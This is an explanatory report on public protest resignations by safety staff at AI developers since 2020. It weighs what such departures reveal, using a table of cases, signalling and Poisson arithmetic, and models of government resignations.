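# Public resignations by safety staff at AI developers: what they reveal and what they change

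## What is a protest resignation, and who has made one at an AI developer?

In a protest resignation, a person leaves a job and publicly gives disagreement with the employer's conduct as a reason. Government ministers, civil servants, company directors and auditors have resigned in this way. Since 2020, people have also done so at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, chiefly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose main AI laboratory is Google DeepMind.

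In September 2026, for example, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on the social platform X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Other departing employees have objected to military contracts or to advertising in a chatbot. How much outsiders can learn from a departure depends partly on the kind of departure, and press reports often don't distinguish between kinds.

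### Departures that look alike from outside

A resignation counts as a protest only if the employee chose to leave and publicly gave a reason that concerns what the employer does. Many departures meet only some of these conditions.

In a silent resignation, someone leaves over the same sort of disagreement but says nothing about it publicly. The difference between the two can be a single public statement. Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. On 14 May 2024 he posted "I resigned", as Fortune (2024) reported the next day. By 17 May he had added that safety had lost out to "shiny products", a remark Goldman and Kahn (2024) used in their headline. If he had stopped at the first post, outsiders could only have guessed at his reasons. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 without a public protest,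 and took much longer than Leike to describe their disagreement over how to develop AI safely.

Staff who leave often never explain why. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by that August, including co-founder John Schulman. Her source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. He suspected that the others shared his view that OpenAI was unready for the technology it was building, but he could not speak for all of them. The eight may include people who resigned in protest without saying so and people who simply wanted another job, but an outsider cannot tell them apart from a list of names.

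A dismissal is the employer's decision, whatever the employee had said beforehand. It may be evidence about the company, but it doesn't show that the employee thought matters were bad enough to give up the job. OpenAI reportedly fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over a leak shortly before Leike left. In January 2026 it fired the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

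Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 is a borderline case. She protested publicly, but she and Google disagree about whether she chose to leave when she did. Managers wanted Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying and said that if they weren't met, she would agree a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says that Google fired her, and Google says that she resigned.

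Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing. A person can do it without leaving, but it can also overlap with a protest resignation. In October 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Suchir Balaji alleged that the company had broken copyright law in training its models, a claim that a court could in principle test. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) covered that allegation alongside the resignation of Miles Brundage, who led a policy team at OpenAI and did not accuse the company of any offence. Coxon's seven posts are a judgement about how two companies behave, from someone who had worked at both. They contain no documents and allege no breach of law.

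An ordinary job change with a critical or gloomy farewell note is the hardest kind of departure to distinguish from a protest resignation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He also said that Google had acted responsibly. Lists of AI protesters often include him, but he objected to the technology and hardly at all to his employer. Brundage's departure is closer to a protest resignation because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish than he had at OpenAI, which is a mild complaint about the employer.

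Loose counting can inflate the number of protest resignations. Tech Brew wrote that at least four senior figures had been "loud quitting" within one week of February 2026, and concluded that people responsible for AI safety were leaving over ethical concerns. Two of the four were Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, who posted friendly farewells (Musk implied that he had pushed them out). Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, did resign in protest, announcing her departure in a *New York Times* essay against advertisements in ChatGPT. The fourth was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. In a two-page letter, he described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" but also crises well beyond AI, and he planned to study poetry. If his letter counts as a protest, two of the four resignations were protests, one of them by a member of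 safety staff.

### Exit and voice

The usual terms for discussing protest resignations come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman argued that when an organisation declines, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or object from within in the hope of repair, which he called voice. People who can leave easily have less reason to complain. Those who care most about quality also tend to leave first, and they would have complained hardest had they stayed. Easy exit can therefore remove an organisation's most vocal critics while its managers still feel little pressure to reform. Loyalty slows this loss because loyal members stay and argue for longer. A protest resignation combines exit and voice, because the person resigning gives up a voice inside the organisation and uses the departure to get a hearing outside it.

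AI researchers can leave easily, since rival developers want the same skills. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems able to do most economically valuable work, had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He described the losses to Goldman as "people sort of individually giving up". Later that year the safety researcher Rosie Campbell also resigned, partly because the workplace had changed since important colleagues left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. This roughly matches the spiral that Hirschman's argument predicts, though a single resignation note is weak evidence for it.

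Staff who resign in protest have usually tried voice first. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop or amend Google's contract with the Pentagon, and left after Google signed it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, he describes a lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and a framework of limits for government contracts that he wrote in his own time, which he says the company never evaluated. Staff can also use voice in public without leaving. After Coxon's posts, two of Anthropic's safety leads, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, endorsed parts of his warning while still in their jobs, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

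### What safety staff do

Safety staff are employees whose job is to study or reduce the harms of AI systems. They test models for dangerous abilities before release and develop training methods that stop a model from, for example, writing malware or explaining how to make a biological weapon. Some also write safety reports for the public. David Robinson, who quit OpenAI in October 2026, had written the reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

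Outsiders depend on safety staff because developers test their newest systems internally, before most others have access, and then decide which results to publish. Safety staff may know what the published report left out. But safety work attracts people who already think AI is dangerous. Goldman noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun consider the safety community's fears overblown, and readers who agree with them will discount testimony from that community.

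### The main departures since 2020

The table lists only the most prominent public departures between 2020 and December 2026, including several that are borderline or do not meet the definition.

| Date | Who | Employer | Role | Safety staff? | Form of statement | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Dario Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic | OpenAI | Research, safety and policy leads | Some | No protest at the time; later interviews | Different view of how to develop AI safely |
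| Dec 2020 | Timnit Gebru | Google | Co-lead, Ethical AI team | Yes | Posts on Twitter | Demand to withdraw a paper. **Disputed:** she says Google fired her, Google says she resigned |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Google | Senior researcher | No | Newspaper interview | To speak freely about AI's dangers; did not blame Google |
| Apr 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Governance researcher | Yes | Press interviews | OpenAI not ready for AGI |
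| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Head of alignment | Yes | Posts on X | Products put ahead of safety |
| Oct 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Head of a policy team on readiness for AGI | Yes | Online essay | Independence and freedom to publish |
| Late 2024 | Rosie Campbell | OpenAI | Safety researcher | Yes | Substack post | Changed culture; more use outside |
| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Senior safety researcher | Yes | Letter on X | Pressure to set values aside; wider crises |
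| Feb 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Research scientist | No | Newspaper essay | Advertisements in ChatGPT |
| Jul 2026 | Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | Safety researcher | Yes | Long online essay | Pentagon contract |
| Sep 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Pretraining researcher | No | Posts on X | Reckless race to superintelligence |
| Oct 2026 | David Robinson | OpenAI | Former lead of transparency work, safety team | Yes | Magazine essay | Too little care between launches |
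| Oct 2026 | Andreas Kirsch | Google DeepMind | AI researcher | Unclear | Press interview | Weak oversight of military AI |
| Oct 2026 | Sofia Liguori | Google DeepMind | Research engineer | No | Letter to colleagues; interviews | Military contracts |

Only eight of the fourteen entries are clearly safety staff. Coxon's entry is the most likely to mislead readers. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* called Hubinger "another Anthropic AI safety specialist", which implies that Coxon was one too. He described his work as research on pretraining, the first large stage of building a language model, in which the model learns general abilities from an enormous body of text. Someone doing that work has a good view of how fast the systems are improving but may not see the results of the company's safety tests, so his testimony on the pace of progress deserves more weight than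 anything he might say about the tests.

A leaver's job also does not determine what they object to. Turner, a safety researcher, left because the Pentagon contract lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Liguori had joined DeepMind to work on routing power through electricity grids and left over contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasted her concern about current practices with other researchers' fears that AI might someday turn against humanity. Kirsch, who resigned the same month, raised both kinds of concern. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate both for current military uses and for developing superintelligence later, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff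 Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

Half of the entries concern OpenAI, five concern Google and two concern Anthropic. Nolan also observed that most public criticism by leavers was aimed at OpenAI and that Anthropic had received little before Coxon. This pattern doesn't show which companies are safer, because they differ in size and in how many safety researchers they employ. A developer with hardly any safety staff could go years without losing one in protest. Such lists also omit silent resignations.

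These departures raise two questions. The first is how far an outsider should revise their opinion of safety inside a company because someone left and complained. The second is what the departure changes in the company, public opinion or the law. The answers don't necessarily go together, because an accurate warning can change nothing, and a company can rewrite its rules after a highly publicized resignation by someone who had the facts wrong.

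## When does a resignation tell outsiders something new?

A resignation is evidence of a poor safety culture only if it was more likely to happen at a company with a poor safety culture than at a company with a sound one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the resignation if the culture is poor, divided by its probability if the culture is sound. A ratio of 1 should not change an outsider's opinion. Even a resignation with an honest and well-argued letter can have a ratio close to 1, because well-run companies also employ people who disagree with them strongly enough to leave.

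An outsider has to ask whether the writer of a resignation letter believes it before asking what it implies about the company. What the writer gives up by resigning mainly helps answer the first question.

### What a sacrifice can prove

An insincere critic can call a company reckless as easily as a sincere one can, but giving up something valuable is harder to fake. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It is informative because it would be too great a sacrifice for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s for job applicants. In his model, an employer can infer ability from a degree even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as less able students find the degree too costly to obtain.

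Employees who think their company's work is dangerous have a reason to resign that their colleagues lack, which is the relief of no longer taking part. A resignation reveals that belief only when this relief decides the matter. That happens when what employees give up by leaving, such as pay, shares and influence over the company's decisions, outweighs what they gain, such as a new job or an audience, but doesn't outweigh the gains and the relief combined. If the gains alone outweigh the losses, employees leave whether or not they think the work is dangerous, so a resignation tells outsiders nothing about what they believe. If the losses outweigh even the gains and the relief combined, both groups stay. In that case, a lack of resignations doesn't show that staff think the work is safe, since high pay may be keeping people who think it is dangerous.

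Coxon's departure from Anthropic fits the informative case fairly well. Employees there must stay six months before they own their first shares, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told the outlet that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This counters the suspicion that AI researchers talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he wasn't financially neutral, but he attacked OpenAI in his posts too.

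Forfeiting the shares shows that he preferred leaving to keeping the money, but it reveals less about why, since someone who quit from exhaustion or to join a rival would forfeit the same shares. Stating a reason publicly carries separate risks, such as a lawsuit, lost friendships or wary future employers. To judge whether the stated reason is sincere, outsiders should compare the consequences of leaving publicly with those of leaving quietly. Sometimes a person is better off leaving publicly, because the statement brings fame.

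### What makes leaving cheap

Having another job lined up most directly lowers the financial cost of resigning, since the new employer may replace the lost pay. A founder who is about to compete with the old employer can also profit from criticising it. Vesting rules matter too. OpenAI told its staff in December 2025 that it would drop its six-month wait before new hires' shares begin to vest, as Nusca (2025) reported in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. An employee who leaves OpenAI after four months may now keep some shares, while Coxon left Anthropic after four months with none. Axios also pointed out that earlier leavers, particularly from Google, had resigned after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

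Employees give up unvested shares if they leave, but those with enough vested stock can give up a salary without hardship. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity after the company's stock market debut in November 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, though the shares are surely spread unevenly. At OpenAI, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock in autumn 2025, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to Tech Brew's *The AI lottery is paying out early*. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo raised the possibility that many of its staff would leave, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* If they do, critical farewell notes will require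 less financial sacrifice and probably become more common, even if nothing inside the company gets worse.

A former employee who still owns shares can lose money by criticizing the company, even if resigning cost them nothing. Two days after Anthropic's stock market debut, MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that insiders held billions of shares they could not yet sell. Anyone holding such shares who persuaded the public that Anthropic was dangerous might lower the price before being allowed to sell. Their criticism is therefore better evidence of sincerity than criticism from someone who has already sold their shares.

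People who resign can also lose or gain things other than money. A senior manager gives up influence by resigning, while a researcher whom managers have stopped consulting gives up little. Hinton's standing did not depend on Google. People with a cause to promote gain a platform from a dramatic exit, and a few may be so committed that they would have resigned whatever they had seen inside. Resignations by those few can be sincere and still have a likelihood ratio of 1, which means outsiders learn nothing from them about conditions at the company.

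### A sincere leaver can be wrong

People give up money and careers for false beliefs as well as true ones. The size of the sacrifice shows how strongly someone holds a belief, but the belief's accuracy depends on what they were able to see. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would do so later, under pressure to race. His main worry, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. His sacrifice is a reason to think that a person close to the work takes this forecast seriously, but it adds very little to any technical case for it.

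Even people who are deeply alarmed about AI don't always resign. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. He and Coxon are both alarmed, but they may have differed in how much they thought they could achieve from inside.

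A large audience does not make a claim more credible. Lichtenberg called Coxon's message nearly identical to Leike's resignation post, but Leike's post drew 6.1 million views in 2024, a small fraction of Coxon's audience.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company employs 200 safety staff, and that in an average year two of them resign in protest if its safety culture is sound and six if it is poor. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If staff decide independently and at a steady rate through the year, the yearly number of resignations follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events. If the mean is m, the probability of exactly k resignations is e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

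The last column of the table assumes that an outsider began the year thinking that a sound and a poor culture were equally likely.

| Protest resignations in the year | Probability if culture is sound | Probability if culture is poor | What the count favours | Chance that culture is poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 0.002 | Sound, 55 to 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.015 | Sound, 18 to 1 | 5% |
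| 2 | 0.271 | 0.045 | Sound, 6 to 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.180 | 0.089 | Sound, 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.134 | Poor, 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.161 | Poor, 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| 6 | 0.012 | 0.161 | Poor, 13 to 1 | 93% |
| At least 1 | 0.865 | 0.998 | Poor, 1.15 to 1 | 54% |

A newspaper reader who remembers one angry letter from the past year knows only that there was at least one. That was nearly certain at the poor company and very likely at the sound one, so it is only 1.15 times as likely at the poor company. A reader who has followed the company all year and knows that there was exactly one letter has much better evidence, and it favors the sound company, where exactly one resignation is about 18 times as likely.

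A resignation always counts against a company, but a year with only one can still count in its favour. Each resignation triples the odds of a poor culture, because the company with a poor culture produces them at three times the rate. Each month that passes multiplies those odds by about 0.72, whether or not anyone resigns in it, because more resignations would be expected from the company with a poor culture. Over twelve months that comes to a factor of about 1/55, so one resignation in a year multiplies the odds by 3/55, or roughly 1/18. It takes four resignations in a year to raise the odds of a poor culture, and six raise them about 13-fold.

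How much a resignation tells outsiders depends on the base rate, which is the number of protest resignations to expect from a company of that size when nothing is wrong. If 1% of safety staff resign in protest each year in a sound culture and 3% in a poor one, a sound company with 600 safety staff would lose six a year, so six resignation letters there would be unremarkable. A team of 20 would lose one person every five years if its culture were sound and three if it were poor. Exactly one letter in a year from that team would be about twice as likely in a poor culture as in a sound one. The same count can therefore be reassuring at a large company and worrying at a small one, so ranking companies by their number of resignations is close to useless.

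The count and the staff total also have to cover the same group of people. Coxon was not on the safety staff, so an outsider who wants to include him must compare the count with the number of employees who might have made a similar protest, which at Anthropic could be most of the 5,300.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The calculation treats six resignations as six separate pieces of evidence, which is wrong if they share one trigger. Suppose that protest resignations come only in walkouts of six, each set off by a single event such as an unpopular contract. The sound company has one walkout every three years on average, and the poor company has one every year. The mean numbers of resignations per year are still two and six. But six resignations in a year now represent one event, with a probability of 0.24 at the sound company and 0.37 at the poor one, so the likelihood ratio falls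 from 13 to about 1.5. A similar problem applies to Google DeepMind in 2026, where Turner, Liguori and Kirsch all objected to military work. Their three departures are good evidence that Google's contracts upset people there, but much weaker evidence about how carefully it tests its models. Resignations can also trigger one another, as staff lose the colleagues who made the job worthwhile.

A larger problem is that nobody knows the mean number of resignations for either kind of company. Suppose an outsider is sure that a company with a poor culture averages six, but thinks a sound company is equally likely to average two or six. That doubt is reasonable, since a company that hires people because they worry about AI may lose more of them over matters of principle. Under these assumptions, exactly six resignations favour a poor culture by less than 2 to 1, down from 13 to 1. The ratio could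 even reverse if a badly run company frightened its critics into silence or barred them by contract from speaking. A rise in resignations at one company, compared with its own earlier rate, is therefore probably easier to interpret than a comparison between companies, provided that its size and its rules on speaking have not changed.

### Who quits: a model from government

To guess the base rate, an outsider needs some idea of which employees leave over a disagreement and which stay. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) presents a mathematical model of that choice for American civil servants. Its opening examples are departures from the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency in 2017.

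The model follows a president and a bureaucrat over two periods, with an election between the periods. Policies are points on a line, with the current policy at zero. One possible president wants to move policy left and the other wants to move it right. The bureaucrat in the examples below leans right, and the results for a left-leaning one are a mirror image. Bureaucrats are either "zealots", who care about policy, or "slackers", who care only about their wages. The bureaucrat in office at the start is a zealot.

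Each period goes as follows:

1. The president and the bureaucrat each decide how hard to work on a new policy. Effort is a number between 0 and 1. It equals the chance of producing a workable proposal, and its cost is its own square.
2. A president who succeeds imposes his favourite policy. A president who fails may accept the bureaucrat's proposal if he likes it better than the current policy. Otherwise the current policy stands.
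3. The bureaucrat either stays and helps to carry out the policy or quits. If she quits, a slacker takes her place and the policy goes ahead anyway.

Quitting doesn't change the policy, so a zealot needs another reason to do it. For Cameron and de Figueiredo, that reason is "clean hands". A zealot who stays to implement a policy she thinks worse than the current one suffers in proportion to how much worse it is, and quitting spares her this entirely. *Quitting in Protest*, an earlier draft by Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2015), included a number between 0 and 1 for how much a leaver still minds the policy, but set it to zero to keep the mathematics manageable. But a zealot who quits loses any chance to shape policy in the next period, so she quits if the harm of taking part now exceeds the value of that chance.

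Nobody quits if the president fails to produce a policy, because the bureaucrat then faces either the current policy or one she wrote herself. If the president does produce a policy, a zealot who dislikes it might still stay, for two reasons.

The bureaucrats furthest from a president's views may be the ones who stay. When a left-wing president imposes a policy, every right-leaning bureaucrat suffers the same loss, because the policy has moved the same distance away from all of them. But those furthest to the right would gain most if a right-wing president won the next election. The formulas in the *On-Line Appendices for "Quitting in Protest"* (2020) can put numbers on this. Suppose the right-wing president's favourite policy is 0.75, his chance of election is one half, and the left-wing president imposes a policy at −0.2. Staying on is worth about 0.003 to a bureaucrat whose favourite policy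 is 0.25, 0.14 to one who agrees exactly with the right-wing president, and 0.25 to one whose favourite is 1.5 or beyond. All three lose 0.2 by taking part, so the first two quit and only the most extreme one stays.

**I can make a difference.** Under a right-wing president, the problem is reversed. He may go so far to the right that a very moderate right-leaning bureaucrat would have preferred no change. She might still stay, hoping that next time a president of the same party will fail to produce his own policy and will accept her milder one. In the model, with the same numbers, few bureaucrats stay for this reason, only those whose favourite policy lies between about 0.371 and 0.375. Others below that range quit, and everyone above it prefers the president's policy to the current one anyway.

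Very moderate zealots therefore leave under almost any president who gets his way. They dislike both parties' policies, and they expect little from future reforms because they are fairly content with the status quo. As power alternates between the parties, slackers replace the moderates who leave. Eventually the agencies contain only committed extremists and people who do little policy work, which Cameron and de Figueiredo call hollowing out. This result depends partly on the assumption that replacements are always slackers, and Cameron and de Figueiredo acknowledge that recruiting new zealots could offset some of the loss.

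The president has little reason to prevent this, because he already has the policy he wanted and, in the model, considers only the current period. The damage is mostly to a later president from the other party, who takes over an agency after his most useful allies have left it. Cameron and de Figueiredo find that a president always does at least as well by developing policy centrally, even when he and the bureaucrat want the same thing, because two attempts are more likely to succeed than one.

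### What carries over to a company

Parts of this seem to apply to AI developers. Turner's account of leaving Google over a contract that went ahead anyway is close to the clean-hands case. Hubinger's decision to stay might be an example of "I can make a difference". But several of the assumptions don't fit a company well.

A civil servant can expect a change of president within eight years, but a founder may control an AI company indefinitely, so employees have much less reason to wait him out. If the extremists lose their motive for staying, there is no longer a reason to predict that moderates will leave first, and Hirschman may be right to expect that those who care most will leave first.

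Pay also works differently in companies than in government. The 2015 draft assumes that bureaucrats earn the same inside government as outside it, and the published version leaves wages out of the main analysis. In an extension, Cameron and de Figueiredo consider paying officials extra to stay through policies they dislike. They conclude that this would be very hard politically, because each president would be paying his opponents to stay for the benefit of a rival successor. Companies don't have this problem, and shares that vest over several years pay employees to stay despite decisions they dislike.

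Unlike a State Department official, an AI safety researcher who resigns can do similar work at a competitor and so keep some influence over the technology. Researchers who are hard to replace may also be able to delay or change a project by leaving, whereas in the model the policy always goes ahead unchanged.

Despite these differences, departures probably still change who is left to resign later. If the people most likely to protest have gone, resignations will fall even if the company hasn't improved, and an outsider who takes the drop as good news will be misled. If Kokotajlo was right that OpenAI's AGI safety staff shrank by nearly half, then at the same rate per person the team should afterwards have produced about half as many protests, and fewer if the remaining members were more patient or less concerned. The fact that most staff stayed also doesn't show that most approve, because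 in the model those who stay include people who detest the policy and people who have no opinion about it.

The model explains who leaves but not what anyone learns from a departure, because it has no outside observer. Everyone in it already knows the policy and how much each player dislikes it.

### What observers can learn from costly protest

Lohmann (1993), *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, models what a political leader can learn from mass protest. People who each hold some private information decide whether to take public action at some personal sacrifice, and the leader judges the state of affairs from the turnout. Some extremists act whatever their information suggests, to push the leader their way. Some moderates care too little about the outcome to act. Only moderates who care enough to act base their decision on what they know. The leader therefore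 subtracts the number of extremists she expected from the turnout, and changes policy only if her estimate of the number of activist moderates passes a threshold.

Applied to resignations, Lohmann's result is an argument for asking of each leaver whether they would have gone if they had seen nothing alarming. A researcher who joined a company in the belief that nobody should build such systems might have left in any event. A researcher who joined as an enthusiast, defended the company in public and then resigned has probably reacted to something. Her opinions are no better than his, but her departure is harder to explain without some event inside the company. (Lohmann's moderates are people whom evidence can sway, which is not quite what Cameron and de Figueiredo mean by the word.)

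Protest can fail to inform even when protesters must sacrifice something to take part and none are extremists. In *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020) model a policy maker who is reluctant to change course and citizens who are keener on change. Both sides would agree on the right policy if they knew the facts, but they differ over which mistake would be worse. Each informed citizen has one imperfect clue and must decide whether to protest.

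A citizen's protest matters only if it tips the policy maker's decision. If the policy maker is hard to persuade, that can happen only when many others are already protesting. A crowd that large is more than enough to persuade the citizen, who favoured change more from the start, so she has reason to protest even if her own information was reassuring. When everyone reasons this way, turnout no longer depends on what people know, and the policy maker is right to ignore it. Protest conveys information only if the citizens' and the policy maker's preferences are close enough or each citizen's information is good enough.

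Battaglini and colleagues tested this with volunteers in a laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants relied on their own clues more than the theory predicts, but in both groups, greater conflict between the two sides made protests less informative, and those playing policy makers gave them less attention. Letting citizens share their clues within small groups before deciding made the protests significantly more informative.

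Safety staff at an AI developer have some of the same difficulties. Each person sees only part of the company, so their clues may be weak, and their most important audience, executives or sceptical legislators, may be hard to persuade. An employee who thinks one more resignation could persuade them has a reason to resign even if her own team's work is going well. The experiments involved games with known rules and small stakes, so they can't show how often anyone at a real company reasons like this. But they do suggest that it matters how a group came to resign together. Six people who resign over the same news provide roughly one piece of evidence. If six people from different teams first compare what they have seen and then resign over the combined picture, their resignations are still a single act, but one based on much better information than any of them had alone.

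## How often do officials resign in protest, and does policy change?

No one knows how often staff at AI companies resign in protest, but several researchers have counted protest resignations in government, where the history is long enough to check what happened to the policies people resigned over.

### Counting protest resignations

The best-known count comes from Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck's book *Resignation in Protest* (1975). They listed Americans who had served between 1900 and 1970 as an assistant secretary or higher in a federal department, or in a senior White House post, and removed anyone who seemed to have left because of illness or old age. That left 389 people who had resigned by choice with good careers still ahead of them. Only 34 of them (8.7%) protested publicly, according to Martin Herz's review in the *Foreign Service Journal* (1975). In Britain, 42 of 78 comparable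 resigners (54%) did.

Weisband and Franck counted criticism as a protest only if it was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" and came between six months before the resignation and two years after it (Shapiro, 1976, *Book Review*). They put everyone else in the silent group, including people who may have had no quarrel with the government. The 8.7% is therefore the share of all voluntary leavers who protested. The share among unhappy leavers is presumably higher, but nobody knows by how much. The 34 protests in 71 years amount to about one every two years across the top of the federal government.

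Weisband and Franck attributed the difference between the countries to what happened to people's careers. The table shows how many later returned to a full-time government post at least as senior as the one they had left.

| | Protested publicly | Left quietly |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 34 (3%) | 73 of 355 (21%) |
| Britain | 19 of 42 (45%) | 15 of 36 (42%) |

The Institute for Government notes that British ministers who resign keep their seats in Parliament. They still have an audience there and can hope for another government post. An American appointee usually has neither an elected seat nor a following. Weisband and Franck thought that an ethic of team loyalty, brought in from business and law firms, also made critics unwelcome after they resigned. They proposed amending the Constitution to make presidents choose their cabinets from Congress.

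Shapiro doubted that the figures could support this. A protester might fail to return because the other party won the next election, or because he no longer wanted to. British politicians who left quietly also returned twice as often as Americans who left quietly, so part of the gap between the countries is unrelated to protest. These objections are fair, but the gap within the United States is hard to explain by chance. If American protesters had returned at the same rate as quiet leavers, about seven of the 34 would have come back, and the probability of one or none returning would have been about four in a thousand. Either protest damaged careers or the protesters differed from quiet leavers in some way that kept them from returning.

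Recent counts are larger, mostly because they use broader criteria. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, found more than 100 "principled resignations" during Donald Trump's first term. She searched lists of departures, news coverage and Twitter, and included any resignation with some indication that disagreement with the administration's actions or Trump's statements had motivated it. Fifty-five of those who left held full-time jobs and 87 held part-time positions, mostly on advisory boards. Barack Obama or his appointees had named 59 of the part-timers, and giving up a seat on a committee advising a president from the other party is a small sacrifice. Only 21 people on her list were full-time career civil servants.

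Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, counted 72 officials who resigned in protest during the second term. CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* uses a narrower rule about motive, counting only officials who resigned publicly after superiors asked them to do something they believed was illegal or contrary to their oath. Common Dreams covered the count in early September 2025, so it spans only about seven months. CREW calls the number "without known precedent", but Clark knew of no list of protest resignations for any earlier administration, so a precedent could easily have gone unrecorded.

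Two disputes seem to account for more than 40% of the 72 resignations. Twenty-one of the officials signed a joint letter when they left the United States Digital Service, a team of government technologists that Trump had turned into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). At least ten more were prosecutors who left over a single corruption case in New York.

Where the motive is unclear, a count depends on the counter's judgement. The Revolving Door Project's *The Would-Be Pawns Sacrificing Their Own Civil Service Jobs* (2026) lists Brian Morrissey, the Treasury's top lawyer, who quit hours after the administration announced a fund that might pay the president's allies. He gave no public reason, and he reportedly thanked Trump in his letter. Richard Barker, a federal prosecutor in Washington state, left in July 2025 but waited until March 2026 to say publicly that he had not wanted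 to charge a group of protesters with conspiracy. He qualifies as a protester under Weisband and Franck's two-year rule, but a count completed at the end of 2025 would have missed him.

Other countries have even less data. *Political death and survival in the Netherlands* (Bovens, Brandsma and Thesingh, 2015) studies all 719 people who served in Dutch cabinets between 1946 and 2010. It opens by saying that little was known about how often ministers resign or why.

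### Departures without a letter

Personnel records let researchers study departures without deciding whose letter counts as a protest, but they give no direct information about motives. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, used the records of 3.5 million civilian employees from 1988 to 2011. They left out the military departments, some sensitive agencies and all political appointees. They treated an employee's last year in the files as the year of departure.

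They then estimated how the chance of leaving in a given year varied with politics, after allowing for age, length of service, education, local unemployment, occupation and agency. The political factors included whether a new president had just taken office and whether the agency's political leaning was opposed to the president's, as with a liberal agency under a Republican. They took the agencies' leanings from a survey of experts on the bureaucracy.

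Only senior officials responded much to a new president. The roughly 7,000 career managers in the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the civil service, left at a rate of 7.7% in an ordinary year and 9.3% in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 departures. The first-year rate includes 1989, when one Republican succeeded another, but a separate estimate using only changes of party gave similar results. A mismatch between agency and president added about half a percentage point a year to the departure rate on average, and 1.7 points in the third year of a presidency.

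Bolton and colleagues estimate that, over three years that include a change of president, about 26% of senior managers leave an agency that is both mismatched and low on the president's agenda. The figure is about 20% when none of those conditions applies. Roughly three-quarters therefore stay even under the least favourable combination. Below senior management, the change of president made little difference to departures.

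Employees in the grades just below the top became slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year. Bolton and colleagues suggest they were hoping to get the jobs their superiors had vacated. If so, each departure gives someone else a reason to stay, and an employer may have several candidates to replace a senior objector who leaves.

During presidents' second terms, agencies at odds with the president lost fewer senior managers than other agencies did. Perhaps the people who objected most had already left, or those who stayed had gained influence with the president's appointees.

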